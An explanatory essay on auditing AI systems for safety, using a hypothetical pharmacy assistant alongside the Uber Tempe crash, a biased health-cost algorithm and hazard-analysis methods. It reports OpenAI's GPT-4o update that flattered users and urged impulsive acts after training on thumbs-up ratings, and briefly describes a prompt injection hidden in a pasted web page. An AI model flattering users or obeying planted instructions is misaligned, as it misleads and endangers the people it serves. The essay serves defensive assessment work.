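The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in a version of IBM's Watson for oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Raji and Dobbe recount that privacy laws kept Watson from using patients' records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. In 2018, a very effective drug appeared for tumours with a particular genetic mutation, wherever in the body they grow. The FDA approved it on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Lung cancer guidelines changed to emphasise testing for the mutation, but four cases would not be enough to change Watson's recommendations.

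It is hard to call this a malfunction, because a system that revised its advice after any four patients would usually be worse. The doctors presumably trusted a small sample because the effect was large and they understood how the drug worked. A system that learns mainly from the number of cases can't take those reasons into account.

Raji and Dobbe write that the programme shut down as a result, and that no doctor had been confident enough to use the tool on actual patients. But the article they cite for the shutdown is from 2017, so a drug from 2018 can't have caused it. The case is good evidence of a weakness in this kind of system, but not of why the project failed.

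The pharmacy assistant could become outdated in two ways. Customers may ask about something new, such as a weight-loss injection released after the model was trained. Or the correct answer to a familiar question may change, for example because researchers discover that two common medicines interact harmfully. This second problem is harder to notice because the conversations look normal and the customers seem satisfied. Regular testing may also miss it. If the chain repeats the same 1,000 questions every month and nobody updates the answer key, the score can stay at 99% while the advice gets worse.

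The chain may not need a new model to fix this. A pharmacist could keep a list of recent safety warnings, which the software adds to the assistant's standing instructions. An assessor can test the arrangement by asking how long it would take to correct the assistant's answers if a warning came out at 5 pm on a Friday. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe a similar duty for carmakers in ISO 21448. Carmakers need to keep monitoring after release because they may have to reconsider their risk evaluation when traffic rules or other assumptions change.

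### Looking for conditions in advance

A what-if session is the simplest way to search. Six or eight people who know different parts of the service go through it step by step and ask what could be different from usual. For every question, they note what would happen, how anyone would find out, and what would prevent harm. The pharmacy chain should invite the employee who deals with wholesalers, who is more likely than any engineer to mention substitute tablets. The group might ask:

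- What if the regulator recalls a medicine on a Friday evening?
- What if one branch loses its internet connection while the app keeps working?
- What if the clocks go back on the night when a customer asks how many hours to wait before her next dose?
- What if a newspaper links a popular heartburn tablet to cancer, and 20,000 customers ask about it the same evening?

The newspaper story could create a backlog for the pharmacists, as the power cut did for Waymo's remote staff. If the assistant refers every worried customer to a pharmacist, and 60 pharmacists can each talk to ten people an hour, the last customer will wait more than 33 hours. The chain could prepare by letting a senior pharmacist approve one answer for everybody.

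The ideas people raise in such a session depend on who is in the room and what has been in the news. A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is more systematic. It comes from the chemical industry, where a team takes one pipe or vessel at a time, states what should happen there, and applies a fixed list of guide words. For example, applying "more" to the flow in a pipe leads the team to ask what would happen if too much liquid came through. Khlaaf cites CV-HAZOP, a version for computer vision, as one of the few attempts to adapt such techniques to AI.

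For the pharmacy assistant, the team might begin with the link to the medication records. This link is meant to give the assistant the customer's current medicines, with the right doses, before it answers.

| Guide word | What goes wrong | Possible cause | Possible harm | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No record arrives | The connection fails | The assistant answers in general terms and misses a clash | Refuse personal advice without a record |
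| More | The record contains a medicine the customer no longer takes | A doctor stopped it by phone | The customer starts taking it again | Ask the customer to confirm the list |
| Less | A medicine is missing | A hospital supplied it | The assistant misses a clash | Ask what else the customer takes |
| Late | A new dose arrives after the customer's question | The branch updates its records overnight | The customer takes the old dose | Show the time of the last update, and refuse if it is too old |
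| Other than | The strength differs from the one in the box | The wholesaler sent a substitute | The customer takes a double dose | Take the strength from the packed box |

The team then moves to the next link, such as the one between the assistant and the pharmacist. Many combinations are dull and some make no sense, but the dull ones take only a minute to dismiss. If someone had applied "more" to the link between Waymo's cars and its remote staff, they would have had to ask what happens when too many requests arrive, though this is easier to see in hindsight. HAZOP is less suited to hazards that arise from several links together, and STPA may be a better choice for those.

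### What a clean test can prove

Suppose that after the search, the team tests the assistant on 10,000 questions and it makes no dangerous mistakes. If the chance of such a mistake is *p* on each question, the chance of getting through *n* independent questions without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For large *n*, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

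After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that would be 300 failures a day. If each of the pharmacy chain's 200,000 weekly users asked one question a week, up to 60 could get a dangerous answer every week.

This is only an upper limit, and the true rate might be zero. The team would need about three million clean trials to lower the limit to one in a million. ISO gives a similar example of a validation target, an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

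The calculation depends on four assumptions, and the true limit is worse if any of them fails:

- The trials are independent. If the team wrote 100 questions and had software rephrase each one 100 times, it may have learned little more than 100 trials would show, and the limit rises towards 3%.
- The trials resemble real use. A test during a normal week says almost nothing about a shortage.
- The checkers recognise every failure. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.
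- The system stays the same. When the supplier updates the model, the old trials no longer count for much.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Once customers are using the assistant, its logs can help estimate how much remains unknown. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that one criterion in ISO 21448 is whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small". Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate something close to this likelihood.

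Suppose staff label 50,000 sessions by the main condition in each, such as "recalled medicine" or "customer abroad", and find that 400 kinds of condition occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next session involves a kind not yet seen is 400 divided by 50,000, or 0.8%.

To see why this works, suppose we set aside each of the 50,000 sessions in turn. Exactly 400 of them have a condition that occurs in none of the others. Each of those 400 would have surprised somebody who had seen only the rest, so it is reasonable to expect surprises at about the same rate in future.

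At 200,000 sessions a week, 0.8% is about 1,600 sessions with conditions that the staff hadn't seen in the sample. Most would be harmless. If 10 of the 400 kinds were dangerous, the same reasoning would predict new dangerous kinds in 0.02% of sessions, or about 40 a week, although an estimate based on only 10 cases is very rough.

The result depends on how people label the sessions. If they count each substituted medicine as a separate kind, they will find many more kinds that occur only once than if they use a single label for shortages. They should therefore agree on the labels before counting.

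The estimate also assumes that sessions are independent and that the future resembles the sample. We can't tell from summer logs how often flu season will produce surprises. Events that affect everybody at once are a more serious problem. A citywide power cut would appear in the logs either not at all or hundreds of times, and hardly ever exactly once, so it would add nothing to the 400. The method works best for the many small oddities of individual customers and can badly underestimate the risk of shared disasters, for which what-if sessions are more useful.

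### What to record after a surprise

Any incident record could usefully start with the questions that California's Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo after the power cut: how many cars had stopped, for how long and why, how this had affected emergency services, whether passengers were inside, what Waymo had changed, and whether other companies had had the same trouble. Smith adds that a company should explain what it doesn't yet know, how it will reduce the risk of similar incidents, and when it has carried out those steps.

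For an AI system, staff should also save the conversation, the data the system received, its standing instructions and the version of the model. Without these, engineers may be unable to repeat the failure. The pharmacy's record of the shortage might look like this:

- **Condition:** From Monday morning, the wholesaler supplied 10 mg tablets in place of 5 mg. Pharmacists changed the labels from two tablets to one.
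- **Discovery:** A customer phoned on Wednesday afternoon to ask why the label and the assistant disagreed. No automatic check had noticed.
- **Effect:** The assistant told 41 customers to take two tablets. Staff reached 39 of them, of whom six had taken a double dose and one had fainted.
- **Still unknown:** Whether the other two customers took a double dose.
- **False assumption:** The tablets in the box have the strength stated on the prescription.
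- **Immediate response:** The team switched off answers about doses of this medicine at 4:40 pm on Wednesday.
- **Lasting change:** The assistant will take the strength from the packed box. The software team is responsible, and the answers stay off until the change passes a test with substituted tablets.
- **Similar conditions to check:** Syrups in a different concentration, and slow-release tablets in place of ordinary ones.

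The record should include both when the condition began and when somebody noticed it. Here the gap was more than two days. That delay is a second problem for the team to solve, because a faster warning would also help with surprises unrelated to tablets.

Staff should record harmless surprises too, such as a substitution that a customer spotted before taking anything. If they report only cases where somebody got hurt, many conditions that occurred once will be missing from the logs, and the Good-Turing estimate will be too low.

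## Which design decisions create or reduce the risk?

The assistant gave the wrong dose when double-strength tablets reached the pharmacy because someone had decided months earlier that it would take doses from the prescription instead of the packed box. The choice was probably reasonable at the time, since the software team already had a link to the prescriptions. If an assessor reviews such choices before launch, the team can still change them easily.

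### Eight decisions to review

For each important decision, the assessor asks why the team made it, which alternatives it rejected, and who accepted the remaining risk. The question about alternatives is often the most revealing, because people can easily invent a reason afterwards. A team that can't name a rejected alternative probably never made a decision and just kept the software's default.

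Asking "Why?" also works better when the question is specific to the decision. The table gives a question for each decision, with invented answers for the pharmacy chain.

| Decision | Question | Rejected alternative | Who accepted the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build it | What would customers lose if we didn't? | More staff to answer the phones | Chief executive |
| Objective and its measurable stand-in | How could the score rise while customers get worse off? | Pharmacists' grades for answers, in place of customers' ratings | Head of product |
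| Data | What do the medication records leave out? | Asking every customer for a full list of what they take | Chief pharmacist |
| Model | What can the supplier change without asking us? | An open-weight model on the chain's own servers | Head of software |
| Interface and defaults | What happens to a customer who reads no notices and changes no settings? | Asking "Is this medicine for you?" before each answer | Head of product |
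| What it may do unaided | What is the worst thing it can do before a person could stop it? | Drafting orders for a pharmacist to approve | Chief pharmacist |
| Fallback | Who takes over, what will they know, and how long will they have? | A pharmacist on call all night | Head of operations |
| Monitoring | Which failure could continue for a week unnoticed? | Software that flags worrying chats to a pharmacist | Nobody |

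The last entry is itself a finding. When the team rejected the flagging software to protect customers' privacy, nobody considered that a dangerous answer could then go unnoticed until a customer complained.

Before anyone has written much code, the assessor should ask whether to build the system at all, because few teams will answer that question honestly after a year's work.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

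On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

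| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and begins a one-second delay | Looks up about a second before impact |
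| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman when the car was still about 350 feet away, but the engineers had designed the software to discard an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object. As a result, it kept treating her as a new, stationary object while she walked steadily across the road. The engineers also hadn't included crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for such crossings.

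Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If only hard braking could prevent a collision, the software waited for the hazard to disappear or the operator to take over. It didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and the car covered about 60 feet in that second. If the software still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits after the delay, it would only slow the car gradually. Uber's engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

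A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But a second limit, on how quickly the braking could build up, would have kept the impact speed at 30 mph or more. A reviewer could easily skip that second limit, mistaking it for a passenger comfort setting.

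The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real car might have done worse. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for the brakes, so Uber could probably have kept the factory system on before the crash.

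All these software choices depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It also found that people monitor automation very poorly and miss more failures when failures are rare. This operator had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

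Uber originally put two people in each car. In autumn 2017, it gave the driver a tablet for recording unusual events and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. The tablet made recording simpler, but the driver now had to look away from the road to use it, and nobody sat beside her to object if she used her phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who checked videos from inside the cars caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. They checked infrequently, so there were probably many more violations. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.

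The poor supervision stemmed from a weak safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees, but no safety department and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager, so the same person was responsible for both running the tests and restraining them.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It treated Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors, including poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. Other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Raji and Dobbe instead give the official cause as Uber's inadequate safety culture.

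Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe her in *Unsafe at any AUC* as a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. She did break a clear rule, but an assessor doesn't have to decide how much she was to blame. Asking what would stop the car if the operator looked away for five seconds would have been enough.

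When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, changed the software to keep an object's movement history after reclassifying the object, and removed the one-second delay. In the company's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it had also reduced its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, so we can't tell whether the delay had been useful at higher speeds.

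### When cost stands in for need

A poorly chosen objective can harm people without causing a crash that someone would investigate. Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so they use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

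The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, not how much care the patient needed. Cost seems a reasonable stand-in for need, because sicker people usually need more care, insurers already have the figures, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. The predictions were also about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and White patients' care $4,995.

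At the same level of illness, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors. Because of these lower costs, the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, even though race was not among its inputs. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score (4.8 compared with 3.8).

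The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

To test alternatives the designers could have chosen, they also trained new models on the hospital's data to predict total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The 3% of patients with the highest predictions were 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions. However, the patients selected by the total-cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those selected by the chronic-conditions model. A health system that mainly wanted to save money might still prefer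 to predict cost, but somebody would then have to accept that fewer Black patients would be selected.

Obermeyer's team then worked with the algorithm's developer on a solution, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that changing what the algorithm predicted reduced the bias by 84%.

Doctors had the final say on many patients, but this did very little to reduce the bias. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.83). If the doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted illness at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

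An assessor should therefore ask for which users the stand-in is a poor measure of the real aim. Suppose the pharmacy chain counts a conversation as successful if the customer doesn't phone a pharmacist afterwards. Deaf customers and those who speak little English would appear to be the most satisfied, because they are less likely to phone whether or not the conversation helped them.

### The GPT-4o update

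In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of the decision to release it.

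OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The GPT-4o update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

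Before OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and some expert testers had reported that the updated model "felt" slightly off. But the company hadn't explicitly told testers to look for sycophancy, and its release process included no test for it, even though its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

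The trial with users was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. The results were likely to be good whether the answers had become more helpful or only more flattering. An assessor should check that a team doesn't test a design with the same proxy measure it used as the objective.

The testers' doubts also had no agreed weight in the decision. Kroll and colleagues argue that an organisation must not only let people raise concerns but also agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, or it will reopen the argument every time. They cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had limited effect if colleagues saw the role as a formality. After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions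 and the user ratings look good.

OpenAI's fallback worked fairly well. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and then restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company that rents a model from a supplier should find out before launch whether the supplier would let it go back to an earlier version.

### Traceability and the design history file

The NTSB published its findings on the Tempe crash 20 months after it happened. Investigators can reconstruct a company's decisions much faster if the company recorded them at the time.

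Traceability means that someone can follow the links between a requirement, its source and the part of the design that meets it. Raji and colleagues take the idea from aerospace and other safety-critical engineering. At the pharmacy, an auditor might start with the law on controlled drugs, find the requirement that the assistant never reorders one, and then find the code that blocks such orders and the test of that code. The auditor could also work backwards from an odd sentence in the assistant's standing instructions to the person who added it. If a link is missing, for example because nobody has tested a requirement, the auditor knows where to look next.

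Nobody can identify which parameters in a language model meet a particular requirement, and changing one part of the training data can affect behaviour that seems unrelated. It is therefore safer to put the most important rules in ordinary software, where an engineer can find and test them.

The design history file comes from medical devices. When Raji and colleagues wrote in 2020, US law required device makers to document every stage of a design:

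- input: what the device has to do
- output: the resulting design
- review: who examined it and what they found
- verification: whether the device matches its specification
- validation: whether it meets its users' needs
- transfer: how the design goes into production
- changes: what the maker altered later

The file also contains a hazard analysis, which the maker must update as it discovers new risks. The amount of control depends on the intended use, ranging from tongue depressors in the lowest risk class to deep brain implants in the highest.

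Raji and colleagues propose an algorithmic version as part of their SMACTR audit. It brings together the ethical review, the social impact assessment, the interviews, the model cards and datasheets, the test results, the risk analysis and the plan for fixing problems. An auditor should be able to use it to reconstruct the key decisions and to check whether the benefits outweigh the known risks. Their worked example of the photo booth omits the file itself, so a team has no model entry to copy. An entry for the pharmacy assistant's power to reorder medicines might look like this:

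- **Decision:** The assistant may reorder a repeat prescription without a pharmacist's approval, at the same dose and only if repeats remain.
- **Reason:** In a four-week count, 31% of calls to branches were about routine repeats, and one customer in 12 ran out of tablets before the new ones were ready.
- **Rejected: no ordering.** This is the safest option, but it would leave customers waiting on the phone.
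- **Rejected: a pharmacist approves each order.** At 40 seconds each, 300 orders would take more than three hours of a pharmacist's day.
- **Hazards:** The customer's health has changed since the doctor wrote the prescription, or somebody else is using the account.
- **Safeguards:** Ordinary software checks the dose, the refill date and the list of controlled drugs. If a customer mentions a pregnancy, the order goes to a pharmacist with a one-line note, which the customer can read.
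- **Evidence:** The note reached the pharmacist in 391 of 400 test conversations that mentioned a pregnancy. The nine failures involved indirect wording, such as "now that I'm eating for two".
- **Remaining risk:** The assistant misses an indirect mention, or the customer says nothing.
- **Accepted by:** The chief pharmacist, on 3 March.
- **Reconsider if:** The supplier changes the model, anyone proposes a wider range of medicines, or one harmful order gets through.

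The last line matters because people tend to treat a signed decision as permanent. A later reader can also use the evidence to challenge the decision. Nine failures in 400 might be acceptable for hay fever tablets, but not for a medicine that can harm an unborn child.

### Why warnings come last

Safety engineers usually try first to remove the hazard by changing the design. If they can't, they add protection that works without the user's cooperation. They rely on warnings and training only for the risk that remains.

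The chain could remove the pregnancy hazard from automatic reordering by stopping the assistant from reordering medicines that are dangerous in pregnancy for any customer who might be pregnant. A pharmacist would handle those orders and ask whether the customer is pregnant. The note in the sample entry is protection, which works most of the time. The weakest option is an on-screen message telling pregnant customers to speak to a pharmacist.

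A warning leaves the hazard in place, and it fails if the user doesn't notice it, understand it or act on it. If 80% of customers read a warning, 90% of those understand it, and 90% of those act on it, the warning protects only about 65% of customers, and probably fewer once they have seen it ten times. Training has similar limits. Uber trained its operators for at least three weeks, including practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and dismissed people for using their phones.

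Warnings, like human checks, can shift the blame without reducing the danger. Kroll and colleagues prefer designs in which the hazard doesn't exist, and think AI developers pay too little attention to such designs.

They also quote a 1915 principle that a factory machine should be unable to continue until the worker has done whatever is needed to stay safe. The pharmacy chain could apply this by having the software print a label only after the pharmacist has opened the customer's note. The pharmacist might still open the note without reading it, but could no longer overlook it completely.

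Removing one hazard can create another. If customers have to wait for a pharmacist, some will run out of their blood-pressure tablets, which is also dangerous. For some hazards, a warning or a question may be the best safeguard available. For example, the chain has no other way to find out about the herbal sleeping pills a customer bought at a supermarket. In such cases, the team should explain in the design history file why it couldn't use a stronger safeguard.

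### Permissions for agents

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions such as clicking buttons, editing files or placing orders. A chatbot's mistake may do no harm if the user ignores it, but an agent's mistake can delete a file or send money before anyone has read its output.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that operate ordinary software. An agent's failures, like other hazards, often become visible later than the decision that made them possible. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the engineers may blame its reasoning, but the underlying mistake may have been giving it access to that folder during setup, which retraining the model would not fix.

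Chen and colleagues also point out that two sets of permissions can look equally capable but differ greatly in how much damage one mistake can do, how easily people can inspect the agent's actions, and whether anyone can reverse them. For example, the pharmacy chain could let its assistant reorder tablets in two ways that would work equally well in a demonstration. It could give the assistant a staff login and let it operate the ordering screen as a pharmacist would. This would need little new software, but one wrong click could change a dose or cancel a stranger's order. The chain could instead build a function that accepts only the number of one of the logged-in customer's own prescriptions. The ordering system would fill in the name and dose, record the order on one line, and let staff cancel it until they had packed it.

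Replacing clicks with commands doesn't automatically make an agent safer. Chen and colleagues note that commands are often easier to log, but that a single command can do as much as many clicks. After one misunderstanding, a command to reorder everything on a customer's record would order several medicines the customer didn't want.

Narrow permissions also help when an agent reads text from people it shouldn't trust. A customer might paste in a web page with a hidden instruction to order medicines for somebody else. A model might try to follow it, but the narrow function wouldn't allow that order. The basic argument is hard to dispute, since an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have, but Chen and colleagues organise other people's findings and don't measure how much harm narrower permissions prevent.

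Some teams will prefer to grant broad access and have a person approve risky actions. This is sensible for rare, irreversible actions. But if the agent asks for approval 200 times a day, the person will probably start approving requests without reading them, which would put them in the same position as Uber's operator.

As with other decisions, an assessor can ask why the agent needs each permission, which narrower version the team rejected, who granted it and when it expires. The assessor should then test the limits without the model. At the pharmacy, the assessor would use the assistant's own credentials to send the ordering system a request for a double dose. If the system accepts the request, the limit exists only in the assistant's instructions, and the team needs to build it into the ordering software.

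## How do these audits fit with established safety engineering?

If an assessor asks the ordering system for a double dose and the system rejects the order, that shows that it enforces the dose on the customer's record. But the recorded dose may be out of date. The doctor may have changed it the day before, and the record could still be wrong even if all the software handled the change as its makers specified.

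Engineers in older industries have methods for finding hazards like this one. AI auditors have borrowed four in particular:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis) | The system's parts or steps, and what each should do | A ranked list of possible failures, with actions |
| Fault tree | One accident to avoid | The combinations of events that would cause it, sometimes with a probability |
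| STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) | The losses to avoid, and a diagram of who controls what | Unsafe actions, their causes, and requirements that prevent them |
| Safety case | The results of other analyses and tests | An argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use |

### Working forwards and backwards

FMEA works forwards from the parts. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe how a team carries it out:

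1. List the functions of a part, or the steps of a process.
2. List the ways each could go wrong, called failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how likely it is.
5. Ask how anyone would notice, and score that too.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
7. Choose actions, starting with the highest numbers.

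In the fifth step, engineers usually give a 10 to a failure that nobody is likely to notice. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale in reverse, which would give priority to the failures that are easiest to catch. A team should therefore check which way the scale runs before multiplying the scores.

A fault tree works backwards from an accident. The team asks what could directly cause the accident, then what could cause each of those events, and continues until it reaches events simple enough for it to estimate their probability. An "or" gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an "and" gate joins causes that must occur together.

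Suppose a customer receives the wrong dose only if the software places a wrong order and the pharmacist misses it. The software uses a corrupted record in one order in 1,000 and picks the wrong prescription in one in 2,000. If the pharmacist misses one wrong order in 20, the probability that an order leads to a wrong dose is about (0.001 + 0.0005) × 0.05, or 75 in a million.

But if the pharmacist checks the box against the same corrupted record, the check can't catch the first kind of error. The probability is then about 0.001 + (0.0005 × 0.05), or 1,025 in a million, which is nearly 14 times as high. Drawing the tree correctly takes more skill than doing the arithmetic.

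### One reorder, analysed twice

At 4 pm on Monday, a doctor halves a customer's dose of a blood thinner. The surgery's computer sends the day's changes to a shared medical record at 3 am. The pharmacy chain copies the shared record at 2 am, so it won't receive this change until Wednesday. On Tuesday morning, the customer asks the assistant for her usual tablets, and it orders the old dose. The pharmacist compares the box with the pharmacy's copy of the record, and they match.

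The chain's team might carry out an FMEA of the record feed, which copies every customer's list of medicines each night. The scores here are invented and cover severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, in that order.

| Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Scores | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy doesn't run | The assistant uses an old record | A full disk | 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 | Refuse orders if the copy is over 24 hours old |
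| The copy stops halfway | Some customers' medicines are missing | A dropped connection | 8 × 3 × 7 = 168 | Compare the number of records sent and received |
| A dose loses its decimal point | A customer gets ten times the dose | Two systems with different formats | 10 × 2 × 6 = 120 | Reject doses outside the normal range |

These are real dangers with easy remedies, and the table gives the team a sensible order for dealing with them. But none of the rows covers the blood thinner, because the feed didn't fail. It ran on time and copied everything correctly, and on Tuesday morning the copy was only a few hours old.

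STPA begins by identifying the harms to prevent. It is based on STAMP, Nancy Leveson's accident model, which treats safety as a problem of control. In this model, accidents happen when the people and machines in charge of a process don't keep it within safe limits. Mylius (2025) sets out the four stages of STPA in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*.

In the first stage, the team names the losses it wants to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. Here the loss is a serious bleed, and the hazard is that the pharmacy supplies a dose the doctor no longer wants. The team then restates the hazard as a safety constraint that the pharmacy must supply only the doctor's current dose.

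In the second stage, the team draws the control structure. A controller can be a person, a department or a program. The doctor sets the dose, the assistant places orders, and the pharmacist releases parcels. The diagram also shows what information returns to each controller. The assistant and the pharmacist receive the doctor's decisions only through the nightly copy.

In the third stage, the team takes each instruction in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe. For the instruction "order the repeat prescription", the answers might be:

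| Possibility | Result |
|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't place the order | The customer runs out of tablets |
| It places the order | The dose is wrong if the doctor has changed it |
| It places the order too early, too late or out of sequence | The order goes through before news of the doctor's change arrives |
| The instruction lasts too long or stops too soon | Doesn't apply, because an order is a single act |

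In the fourth stage, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts covering the controller's decision rules, its picture of the process, the process itself, the equipment that carries out instructions or reports back, and any delays. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, follows Leveson in arguing that accidents often occur when a controller's picture of a process doesn't match reality. On Tuesday morning, the assistant and the pharmacist have the same wrong picture, so the pharmacist's check gives no protection.

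The analysis ends in requirements. One could be to have the ordering system check the shared record at each order. This would have caught Monday's change by Tuesday morning, but not a change made an hour before the order. Catching that would require surgeries to send changes immediately or the assistant to ask whether the doctor has changed anything.

An invented example can't show which method finds more hazards. An FMEA team might have found this one if it had defined the feed's function as "tell the assistant which dose the doctor currently wants", and the guide word "late" in the earlier HAZOP table nearly covers it. FMEA relies on the team to think of that definition, while STPA requires the team to ask what each controller knows and when. But an STPA team might not think of the lost decimal point until the last stage, if at all.

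### The dispute over FMEA

Raji and colleagues put FMEA at the centre of their SMACTR audit. Khlaaf objects that engineers developed FMEA for hardware, whose parts fail at random. A manufacturer can run thousands of pumps, record how long they last, and plan for failures. Software doesn't wear out. If two parts of a program wrongly change the same data at the same moment, the error will recur whenever the timing does, and only a design change will prevent it. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and Khlaaf classes AI system failures as systematic.

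The difference matters when a team adds a backup. A second disk will usually survive a random failure of the first, but a second copy of the same language model will probably miss the same indirect mention of a pregnancy, so it adds almost no protection.

Khlaaf is right that AI systems have no good equivalent of the failure rates measured for hardware, but Raji and colleagues don't depend on such rates. They use FMEA mainly to list methodically what could go wrong, and that list can include systematic failures. It is harder to answer Khlaaf's other objection, that a list organised by parts tends to miss harm caused by how the parts interact. The two nightly timetables are an example of such harm.

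Later researchers have mostly agreed with Khlaaf. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered and rejected FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP, because the first two focus on component failures and the third assumes a process with a clear design intent. They made this choice on theoretical grounds and did not test the methods against each other on the same system.

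The disagreement is also narrower than it seems, because Khlaaf accepts FMEA for hardware components as long as it is part of a wider assessment. For the pharmacy assistant, FMEA would suit the record feed, the label printer, the login page and the emergency phone line, which all have clear functions and recognisable ways of failing. It would also suit human steps, such as handing an order from one shift to the next. It is least useful for the language model, since nobody can divide it into parts with separate functions.

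Khlaaf recommends building the wider assessment on MIL-STD-882E, a system safety standard that the US Department of Defense published in 2012. A team that follows it plans the work, identifies hazards in the whole system, assesses their severity and probability, reduces the risks, checks that the reductions worked, and gets a named authority to accept the remaining risk. The team then keeps tracking the hazards until the system is retired.

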